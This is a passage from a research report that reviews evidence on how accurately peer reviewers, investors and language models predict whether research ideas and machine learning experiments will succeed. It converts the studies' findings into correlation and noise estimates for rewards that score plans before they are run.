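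After statistical adjustments, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at low levels of novelty, slightly more novelty raised the score. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, reports that doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the penalty.

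The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the random assignment suggests. Random assignment made the evaluators of different proposals comparable, but not the proposals themselves. Nobody measured how the projects turned out, so the most novel proposals may have been worse, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge.

The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, or about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals. The adjusted estimate of 2.67 uses 689 scores of proposals from applicants inside the university. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is only about 50 proposals, and the model adjusts for topic, format and the applicants' publication records.

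More recent evidence supports this. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that NIH was markedly less likely to renew riskier grants, by all four measures of risk they used, and that the penalty was larger for new investigators. But reviewers of a renewal can see what the first grant achieved, so they may be penalizing risky projects that failed, not just underrating ambitious plans.

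Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence of another bias, because it rests directly on the random assignment. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators. The researchers attribute this to experts noticing more flaws. The same thing may have happened in the execution study, where reviewers found more to criticize once they had seen the experiments. If specialists judge some of an agent's plans and generalists judge others, the plans judged by specialists will be at a disadvantage.

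Reviewers penalized novelty in medicine but rewarded it in the study of prompting ideas, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. The prompting study used reviewers' own impressions of novelty, and people may find an idea more novel when they already like it. The medical study measured novelty from keywords instead. Reviewers may like ideas that seem fresh but are still easy to follow, and distrust ideas that depart further from what they know.

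Language models used as graders may also overrate ideas that sound new and underrate ideas that anticipate real research trends. *HindSight* (2026) reports this pattern after scoring ideas by how closely they match influential papers published later. Matching later papers is an imperfect test of quality, since a good idea that nobody pursued would score zero.

### What kinds of ideas models favor

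The execution study covered only prompting ideas, and a model from 2024 wrote the AI proposals. The results may not apply to other kinds of research or to newer models, which might write more careful plans. But newer models still tend to propose different kinds of ideas than people do.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and, for each one, identified four to eight earlier studies it had built on. They gave nine language models summaries of the earlier studies, asked for a new idea, and compared the answers with what the human researchers had done.

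Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, aimed to bridge separate areas of research or methods, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often proposed a specific change to an existing method. In a closer analysis of two models, "replace" described the central step in 9% of human ideas and 1% of the models' ideas, while "integrate" described it in 2% of human ideas and 34% of the models' ideas.

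Turning on longer reasoning made the models' ideas less varied. The share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference between human and model ideas. The human ideas had all led to published papers, and a language model extracted them after the results were known. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also instructed the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages proposals that connect those papers, although they report that other wordings gave similar results. They didn't test whether any of the models' ideas worked, and a preference for combining methods isn't necessarily a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same preference, but an automatic grader rated its ideas about as specific as the human ones.

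*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) also found that AI ideas were further than human papers from where research went next. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the following year's research frontier, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work.

Because of these habits, a grader's taste can become a bias for or against a whole group of authors. For example, a grader who slightly overrates proposals to combine two methods will overrate many more AI plans than human ones.

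Studies of newer models still rely mostly on judgments made before execution. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blinded reviewers rate proposals from six models, four of them released in 2026, alongside papers from the same year. They give a score for expected success, which is still a forecast.

A larger version of the execution study should now be much cheaper, because models can carry out many of their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each tried to carry out 50 of their ideas, and a large share of the attempts produced valid results. Researchers would still need to check that the agents had run the experiments as planned. When Si and colleagues tried automatic execution in 2024, their agent often skipped or changed steps, so its results could be misleading even when the code ran.

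## How well can language models predict whether an idea will work?

When language models predict how a change to a machine learning program will affect its score, the best models' predictions account for about half of the variation in the results. Grant reviewers and startup investors have predicted outcomes far less accurately, but the models' test was easier in several ways.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for eight MLE-bench tasks. For each task, they started from a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's public leaderboard. Three models each proposed four changes to the program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas, and each run lasted at most 15 minutes.

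Five models then predicted each new score from the task description, the current code and its score, the idea, and the changed lines of code. The table shows the results for the 269 ideas that remained after the team removed failed runs and unusable predictions. R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results, and measures the share of variation they have in common.

| Model | R² | Correlation | Right direction |
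|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

If the results are normally distributed, these correlations mean that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first will achieve, on average, about 70% of the gain of the best idea available, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's first choice.

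Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on the task of detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so one or two extreme results can change these figures a lot. For example, one task was to predict whether a request for a free pizza would succeed, and one idea was to tell the program whether the giver's username was known. A known giver means somebody bought the pizza, and the score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54.

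Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favor their own ideas. Models' predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). Which model wrote the code also made little difference. When two models each carried out the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas.

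### Do models underestimate large effects?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When they plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones, the fitted line had a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and 0.21 for Kimi K3, where 1 would mean the predictions matched the size of the changes. For ideas that improved a score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

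But any imperfect forecaster would show this pattern, even an unbiased one. Some of the ideas with the largest actual effects did well for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so a sensible forecast for them will be too low.

Someone deciding what to run needs to know the reverse, which is how large the actual change tends to be for a given predicted change. That slope equals R² divided by the reported slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models, so all five models' predictions were, if anything, too large.

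### Ideas meant to fail

The models probably look better in this test than they would in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to make it worse. They did this to get a balanced range of results, and the harmful ideas had to be plausible proposals without deliberate errors. An agent choosing its next experiment would be comparing only ideas meant to improve the score.

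The ideas often had the intended effect. About 67% of those meant to help did help, and only about 19% of those meant to harm helped. Someone who knew only which ideas were meant to harm would therefore predict the right direction up to 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 did better, at 82%, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse. The descriptions contained no hints about the intended direction, but a model may still recognize the kind of idea that another model would propose as a plausible failure.

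Mixing in harmful ideas also widens the range of results, which raises R², just as a wider pool of applications raises the correlation for grants. If the predictable part of the variation were half as large among sincere proposals and the unpredictable part stayed the same, Opus 5.5's R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.32. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and the resulting noise makes the models' predictions look less accurate than they are.

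Two other studies from October 2026 used only sincere proposals. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or as a team of copies of itself, proposed five small experiments per paper. For each experiment, it set a threshold for success and estimated the probability of reaching it. It then ranked the five. Other models tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

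Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, a modest improvement over the 0.240 from always predicting the average success rate on the other papers. This improvement isn't directly comparable with an R², partly because success depended on how strict a threshold the agent had chosen.

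The agents' own research didn't measurably improve their forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, forecast about equally well (the difference was 0.006 in the agent's favor, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.021). If this holds more widely, a separate grader loses little by not having followed the agent's reasoning, as long as the proposal is complete.

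The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. Three models judged the value of the finished experiments, and the agent's first choice was the one they valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But agents usually ranked experiments roughly in the order they had written them, and picking the first one written did almost as well. The difference of 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

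*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments that models and human experts had proposed while trying to improve a score. The predicting models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and kept them private. The MLE-bench tasks come from public competitions, so a model may partly remember what worked in them.

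Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because results vary randomly between runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. Their advantage is slightly smaller over another simple rule, predicting the best score so far, which had an error of 0.561.

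### Choosing between two ideas

Many studies use the pairwise method, in which a model reads a task and two candidate solutions and picks the one it expects to do better, instead of predicting a score. The model doesn't need to know what scores are typical for the task, and random guessing is right half the time. Language models often favor whichever candidate comes first or second, so researchers either balance the order across pairs or ask about each pair twice, once in each order.

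Zheng and colleagues used this method on 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had already run. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. A rule that always picked the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, so the models weren't just picking the more complex one.

Ranking longer lists was harder. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked three to five programs, the rank correlation between its order and the true one was 0.22 to 0.25. It put the best of five programs first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

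Running both programs can also pick the wrong one, because agents usually measure accuracy on data they have set aside, and the final test uses different data. The program that scored higher on the agent's own data did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs. Prediction therefore improved on a coin toss by about half as much as running both programs would have, and it took seconds instead of hours.

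Zheng and colleagues built an agent, FOREAGENT, that predicts which programs will work before running them. At each step it writes ten possible improvements, and a model compares them in pairs, accepting a choice only if its confidence reaches 0.7. The agent then runs only the top candidate and uses the measured result to guide the next step. Over five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time that a similar agent without prediction needed. Its final results, measured against human competitors, were 6% better than that agent's. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the agent was tested only three times on each task. Even a weak predictor can help in this design, because a wrong prediction uses up one run and the agent still learns the real result.

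### Models trained on past results

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task, can make a model much better at predicting the results of similar experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether models could predict which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes related papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose from 51.9% to 77%.

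Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than chance, but they asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Random guessing on each question would score only 25% under this rule. But a model that always picked the longer description would give consistent answers and could be right about half the time. So the 51.9% score may reflect some skill, but doesn't prove it.

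In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a small model can learn the task too. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which can run on a single processor. The table shows its accuracy under the same strict scoring.

| Test pairs | Large model without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned 8B models |
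|---|---|---|
| Language leaderboards | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 46.0% (GPT-5) | 41–49% |
| Wen and colleagues' pairs | about 51% (GPT-4.1 with retrieval) | 56–67% |

The small model's large advantage over GPT-5 disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, so it had probably learned a lot about language benchmarks in particular. The training and test pairs also came from many of the same leaderboards, where newer methods usually beat older ones, and most of the fine-tuned versions favored newer ideas among the pairs with the largest differences. But the good results on Wen and colleagues' pairs, which came from a separate collection, suggest that the models had also learned something more general.

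Both datasets have a problem with hindsight because language models wrote the descriptions of the ideas from finished papers. The models were told to leave out the results, but the researchers who wrote the papers already knew which method had won and may have described it more carefully. Wen and colleagues checked for such clues by having a language model suggest 289 features that might give away the winner, such as greater complexity. The fine-tuned model's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature pointed to the right idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one. Surface features therefore help the model, but they don't explain most of its accuracy.

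### Human experts and unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 language researchers to judge 45 of the pairs. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time. Counting only the expert who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raised the human result to just 60.0%.

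However, the test had only 45 pairs, of which the system got 29 right and the experts 22. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are roughly 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the evidence that the system is better is suggestive but not strong. The system had also trained on thousands of examples with known answers, while the experts had no special practice at the task.

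The most realistic test asked the system to predict, for 33 pairs, whether a new idea would beat an existing method. The new ideas came from the study in which researchers had carried out human and AI proposals. Nobody had published these ideas, so the system could not have seen the results during training. It was right for 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%), which could be due to chance. Always choosing the existing method might also have done well, since the typical idea in that study was not a clear success. Wen and colleagues suggest using the system as a reward for training models that generate ideas, but that would need stronger evidence.

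### Predicting what a program will print

*MLE-World* describes a small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 497,000 logged runs of agents' programs. More than half of those programs had crashed. For new programs on the same 17 tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. It also predicted the program's validation score to within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time. A simple baseline based on past scores for the task did so 55.2% of the time, which makes that result less impressive than it sounds.

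Results again depend heavily on the training data. On three tasks outside it, the share of matching outputs fell to 53.3%, which still beat the larger models. The model recognized every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because running time depends on the size of the data and the network and on how long the program trains.

When an agent used the predictions to choose among four candidate programs at each step, its average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and 52nd, depending on how it chose. Most of these gains were small enough to be due to chance. Running programs mainly when the prediction was uncertain or the predicted score was a new best had a clearer benefit, saving 30% to 40% of the running time without a clear loss in quality.

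### Records of past experiments

A model can also use past results without training if someone includes them in its instructions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this with 2,653 experiments from nine research projects. Their term "research world model" means a model that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The experiments included changes to learning rates, network designs and training methods, and took about 172,000 hours of processor time.

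Without results from earlier experiments, Claude Opus 5's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains in five of the projects. Giving it earlier results from the same project raised the correlation to 0.77. Results from other projects helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a different group of five projects.

In one project, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of records with that of better models and more reasoning. The correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

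Much of this improvement comes from the records themselves. Within the same project, a simple statistical method that predicts an experiment's result from the most similar past experiments reached 0.78. With records from other projects, it averaged only 0.36. For example, the method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help a new project because it had usually helped in others. But the new project already used Muon, and the change made its results worse. Opus 5 predicted this drop almost exactly, even without records. Language models seem to be most useful for judging whether an old result applies to a new situation.

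Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model picked 3 of 16 experiments to run, giving it records from the same project reduced the gain it missed by an average of 58%. Over eight rounds, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger with such records than without them.

### Reward curves and failures

Researchers often stop an experiment early if it looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of each of 682 training runs, along with its settings and description, and asked them to predict the rest. The models saw early results as well as the plan, but their predictions still show which results are hard to predict even after a run has begun.

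Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with a baseline that repeats the last value, and measured how much of the baseline's error the forecast removed. Loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, usually falls smoothly. For loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol removed about 66% of the baseline's error, only slightly more than the 62% removed by the best curve-fitting method, which used no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself. Reward curves in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and for these Claude Opus 5 removed 43% of the error, compared with 13% for curve fitting. For runs shared by members of the public, which often had few measurements, it removed only 31%.

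Failures were even harder to predict. When a failure was only 2% of the run's budget away, the best models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time. Earlier warnings were less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the models caught fewer than half of the failures. An agent that relied on these forecasts would still waste many runs.

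Here too, showing GPT-5.6 Sol the curves of three similar past runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. Letting models analyze the data with code or search the literature helped little and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models. In half of them, a code change froze part of the network after the portion of training that the forecasters, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could see. Both forecasters correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed only in this change. All the pairs tested the same change with different settings and random starting values, so this is closer to one correct prediction than to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would increase loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

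### Why some forecasts are better than others

How widely the candidates' results vary explains some of the differences in accuracy. Mule and colleagues' best model was right 71% of the time for pairs of ideas whose results were one standard deviation apart, and about 85% of the time for pairs two or three standard deviations apart. When Bansal and colleagues excluded ideas with very small effects, models predicted the direction of a change more accurately. An agent's proposals are likely to become more alike as a project matures and the obvious improvements run out, so choosing among them should become harder.

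A grader also needs information about the situation in which the plan will be carried out. In Zheng and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 56.7% accurate when it read only the task and the code, and 61.3% accurate when it also read a report on the data. A report on the wrong data gave no real improvement, which suggests that the report's content helped and not just the extra text. In Bansal and colleagues' study, removing the changed lines of code lowered R² for the three strongest models, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Many of the best results come from graders that read finished code, and someone who scores a short written plan has less information than those graders had.

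Some results are easier to predict because they depend mostly on things a reader can see, such as a syntax error that will crash the program. Whether a network will learn to earn more reward is harder to predict because it depends on thousands of random steps that no description contains. Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine learning experiments with clear numerical scores, many of them small and quick to run, so we can learn little from it about how well models would predict the results of a medical study or a new business.

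Newer models predict better, but progress is slow, and making models larger doesn't seem to be enough on its own. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of the Qwen family, accuracy barely improved between models with 30 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the error on their scale has fallen by about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap to a perfect forecaster around October 2030. Meanwhile, the computing time the best models need to match a human expert's results on the same set of tasks has halved about every three months since December 2025. Models may be improving at research mainly by learning more from each result, and less by getting better at predicting results in advance.

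## How much noise does a plan-level reward carry?

When evaluators score funded grants and new ventures, the noise in their scores has roughly 100 times the variance of the signal. In the best forecasts of small machine learning experiments, noise and signal are about equal. The studies behind these figures report accuracy as a correlation, the share of variation explained, or the percentage of pairs that a grader ordered correctly. To compare them, we can convert each measure to r, the correlation between a plan's score and its result.

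### From correlation to noise

Suppose a plan's score is its eventual result plus an error that has nothing to do with the result. Call the variance of the results V and the variance of the errors N. The scores then have a variance of V + N. The covariance between scores and results is just V, because the errors add nothing to it. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

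r = V / √(V × (V + N)), which means r² = V / (V + N).

Solving for the noise gives

N / V = (1 − r²) / r².

The noise has about the same variance as the signal at r = 0.70, 7 times the variance at 0.35, and 99 times at 0.10. When r is small, halving it roughly quadruples the noise variance relative to the signal's.

This model treats every mismatch between score and result as an error in the score. Some of the mismatch is luck during execution, such as a good random starting value for a network, which no grader could foresee. An outcome reward based on one run contains the same luck, so the ratio N / V makes plan-level rewards look somewhat worse than they are in comparison with outcome rewards.

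### The chance of ordering a pair correctly

Take two plans at random. Let x be the difference between their scores and y the difference between their results, each divided by its standard deviation. If scores and results are normally distributed, then

y = r × x + √(1 − r²) × z,

where z is a standard normal variable independent of x. Now plot x and z as a point on a plane, with x running horizontally. Because x and z are independent and equally spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center.

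The grader has ordered the pair correctly when x and y have the same sign. If x is positive, y is also positive whenever the point lies above a line that slopes downward at an angle of arcsin(r). The directions with positive x cover 180 degrees, or π radians. The upper half of them always count as correct, and so does a further angle of arcsin(r) below the horizontal. The same holds when x is negative, so

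chance of ordering a pair correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

*The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) credits this formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons. These correlate at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time.

Inverting the formula gives r = sin(π × (p − 1/2)), where p is the share of pairs a grader orders correctly. A grader that orders 61.5% of pairs correctly has an r of about 0.35.

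### The evidence on one scale

| Evidence | r | Noise ÷ signal (variance) | Pairs right | How the setting affects r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded NIH grants with scores of 20 or better (Fang and colleagues) | 0.09 | 127 | 53% | Too low for a mixed pool, because rejected applications have no results |
| Companies funded by one venture firm (Kerr and colleagues) | 0.10 | 99 | 53% | Too low for a mixed pool, because the firm had already chosen these companies |
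| MIT mentors' interest in ventures (Scott and colleagues) | 0.13 | 58 | 54% | Slightly too low, because few mentors volunteered for any one venture |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 comparing programs (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.35 | 7 | 61.5% | Too high, because the pairs exclude near-ties |
| Running both programs on the agent's own data (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.64 | 1.4 | 72% | Probably too high, because the pairs exclude near-ties |
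| Claude Opus 5.5 forecasting changes to programs (Bansal and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.0 | 75% | Too high because half the ideas were meant to fail, but too low because each ran only once |
| Claude Opus 5 with records from the same project (Wang and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.6 | 79% | Too high for a new project, which has no records |

Corrections for range restriction can be large. The rough estimates in earlier sections put r at about 0.25 for all NIH applications and at most 0.29 for all the companies a venture firm considers. Even at these values, the noise would have 11 to 15 times the variance of the signal.

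Running an experiment doesn't remove all the noise either. In Zheng and colleagues' study, an outcome reward based on the agents' own measurements (r = 0.64) would have about a fifth as much noise as a reward based on DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions, but still more noise than signal.

The rank correlation of about 0.23 that DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved when it ranked lists of programs is lower than the correlation of 0.35 partly because those lists had only three to five programs each, and short lists give lower rank correlations. If r were 0.35, the average rank correlation would be about 0.25 for lists of three and 0.28 for lists of five, so the measured value implies an r of about 0.3. Removing near-ties from the pairs could explain some of the remaining gap. If a tenth of all pairs had been near-ties that the model ordered correctly half the time, including them would have lowered its accuracy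 to 60.4% and r to 0.32.

The normal model underestimated how often AI models predicted the right direction in Bansal and colleagues' data. For changes that are equally likely to help or harm, the formula for pairs also gives the chance of predicting the right direction. It gives 75% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3, but they were right 82% and 69% of the time. All five models were right more often than the formula predicts, by 5 to 8 percentage points, probably because most ideas had small effects and a few had very large ones. A large miss on one extreme idea lowers the correlation a lot but counts as only one wrong direction. The models are therefore probably better at ordering typical pairs than their correlations imply.

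### Choosing one plan out of ten

Return to the company that can run only one of its agent's ten proposed experiments. If we draw ten values from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The plan with the best score is therefore about 1.54 standard deviations above average in score. Its expected result is r times as far above average:

expected gain = r × 1.54 standard deviations of the results.

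Suppose the experiments' effects on the classifier's accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A grader with an r of 0.09 would gain the company about 0.14 points over a random choice, one with 0.35 would gain 0.54, and one with 0.70 would gain 1.08. Running all ten experiments and keeping the best would gain 1.54.

Foster and colleagues' system offers a practical check because it chooses among 15 candidates at each step. They tested it on 20 machine learning tasks, scored from 0 for the worst result from any agent to 1 for the best published result. An agent that ran a random candidate at each step averaged 0.684. When the language model Qwen3.6-27B chose the candidate by reading the plans and code, the average rose to 0.711. When the researchers instead ran all 15 candidates and kept the one that did best on validation data, without counting the extra computing time, the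 average was 0.748.

The model's choices therefore captured about 42% of the available gain. In the normal model, the share captured equals r, so this implies an r of about 0.4, close to the figure from Zheng and colleagues' pairs. The comparison is rough because the scores reflect many choices over a 24-hour search, and each choice affects which candidates come next. Foster and colleagues also tested a version that ran small pilot experiments before choosing. That version scored 0.729, or 70% of the available gain, even though the pilots used some of the agent's 24 hours.

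### Why the winner disappoints

The plan with the highest score will usually do worse than its score suggests, even if the grader has no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this follows from choosing the highest estimate. Being good and being overrated both help a plan come first, so the winner tends to be both.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that when scores are unbiased, the highest-scoring plan is not underrated on average. That plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, but its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best plan's error, which averages zero.

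If ten plans are equally good, the winner's score overstates its value by 1.54 standard deviations of the error, and its lead over the other plans is due entirely to error. With 30 plans, the overstatement is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between plans reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For an example with three plans whose true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation. The chance of choosing the best plan was 73%.

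If the score is the result plus an independent error, as the noise model assumes, only a fraction r² of the winner's apparent lead is real. The table applies this rule to the ten experiments, again assuming that their effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

| r | Winner's predicted lead over the average plan | Winner's actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 17.1 points | 0.14 points |
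| 0.35 | 4.4 points | 0.54 points |
| 0.70 | 2.2 points | 1.08 points |

A good forecaster makes cautious predictions and would not predict a 17-point lead when real effects are around 1 point. This caution removes much of the shortfall between predicted and actual results. Opus 5.5 was already mostly this cautious in Bansal and colleagues' test, where the actual gain averaged about 0.8 points for each point it predicted. If it chose among ten similar ideas, the winner's predicted lead would be about 1.34 standard deviations and its actual lead about 1.08.

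Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such plans usually are. In the noise model, this means multiplying each plan's difference from the average by r². If all the scores are equally noisy, this makes the estimates more realistic without changing the order of the plans.

Adjusting scores for noise can change the ranking of plans when some are harder to judge than others. Suppose the true effects of familiar and unusual experiments both have a standard deviation of 1 point, but the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for familiar experiments and 3 points for unusual ones. The predicted leads should then be multiplied by 0.5 for familiar experiments and 0.1 for unusual ones. A familiar experiment with a predicted lead of 2 points has an expected lead of 1 point, while an unusual one with a predicted lead of 4 points has an expected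 lead of only 0.4. A reward based on the raw scores would favor the unusual experiment even though it is the worse choice, and would make this mistake more often the harder a plan was to judge.

Errors that all the plans share don't change the winner, and Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors also reduce the disappointment.

### What more graders buy

Averaging several graders' scores raises r, but only up to a limit. Put every score on a scale with a variance of 1. Let each grader's scores correlate with results at r, and let any two graders' scores correlate at ρ, the reliability of one grader. The sum of k scores has a covariance of k × r with the standardized result and a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

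validity of k graders = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

As k grows, this approaches r / √ρ. If a single grader has an r of 0.10, and reliability is the 0.26 that Mutz and colleagues found for one reviewer at the Austrian Science Fund, three such graders together would reach an r of 0.14, ten would reach 0.17, and an unlimited number would reach only about 0.20. At that limit, they would order 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% for a single grader, and the noise would still have 25 times the variance of the signal.

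Other estimates of reliability give similar limits. Hesselberg and colleagues found a range of 0.18 to 0.29 in Norway, which puts the limit between 0.19 and 0.24. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists single-reviewer values of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23, along with an outlier of 0.80 from a study that modeled the review process differently. The outlier would put the limit at only 0.11. For a given r, averaging helps more when graders disagree more, because more of their error is individual.

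These examples start from one grader's r. The NIH correlation of 0.09 already describes a panel's score, so extra reviewers would add less there.

Asking one language model the same question many times resembles the high-reliability case. If its answers correlate at 0.8 with one another and each correlates at 0.35 with results, averaging any number of them can raise the correlation with results only to 0.39. If several different models were each as accurate but their answers correlated at only 0.4 with one another, the correlation between their average and results could approach 0.55.

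### What noise costs a learning agent

An agent in training can learn from patterns across many plans, so not every score has to be right. Suppose plans that add training data produce results half a standard deviation better, on average, than plans that enlarge the network. With perfectly accurate scores, the grader must score 32 plans of each kind before the difference in average score is twice its standard error. With noisy scores, the number is 32 / r², which is about 65 at an r of 0.70, 260 at 0.35 and 4,000 at 0.09.

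Noise therefore multiplies the number of plans needed by 1 / r². Scores with an r of 0.35 would require about 3.3 times as many plans as the agents' own measurements in Zheng and colleagues' study. Since a model can judge a plan in seconds and a run can take hours, the plan-level reward could still take much less time. But this calculation doesn't account for bias.

### Estimates by type of task

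The ranges below are this report's own estimates, because no study has measured them directly. They apply to a competent grader judging plans that don't come from an agent trained to make them appealing. The last column uses standard deviations of the results.

| Type of plan | r | Noise ÷ signal (variance) | Pairs right | Gain from choosing 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a machine learning program, with records from the same project | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2–1.8 | 70–86% | 0.9–1.4 |
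| Change to a machine learning program, without records | 0.3–0.6 | 1.8–10 | 60–70% | 0.5–0.9 |
| Grant application in a mixed pool | 0.1–0.25 | 15–99 | 53–58% | 0.15–0.4 |
| New venture in a mixed pool | 0–0.3 | 10 or more | 50–60% | 0–0.5 |
| Open-ended research idea, before any code exists | 0–0.3 | 10 or more | 50–60% | 0–0.5 |

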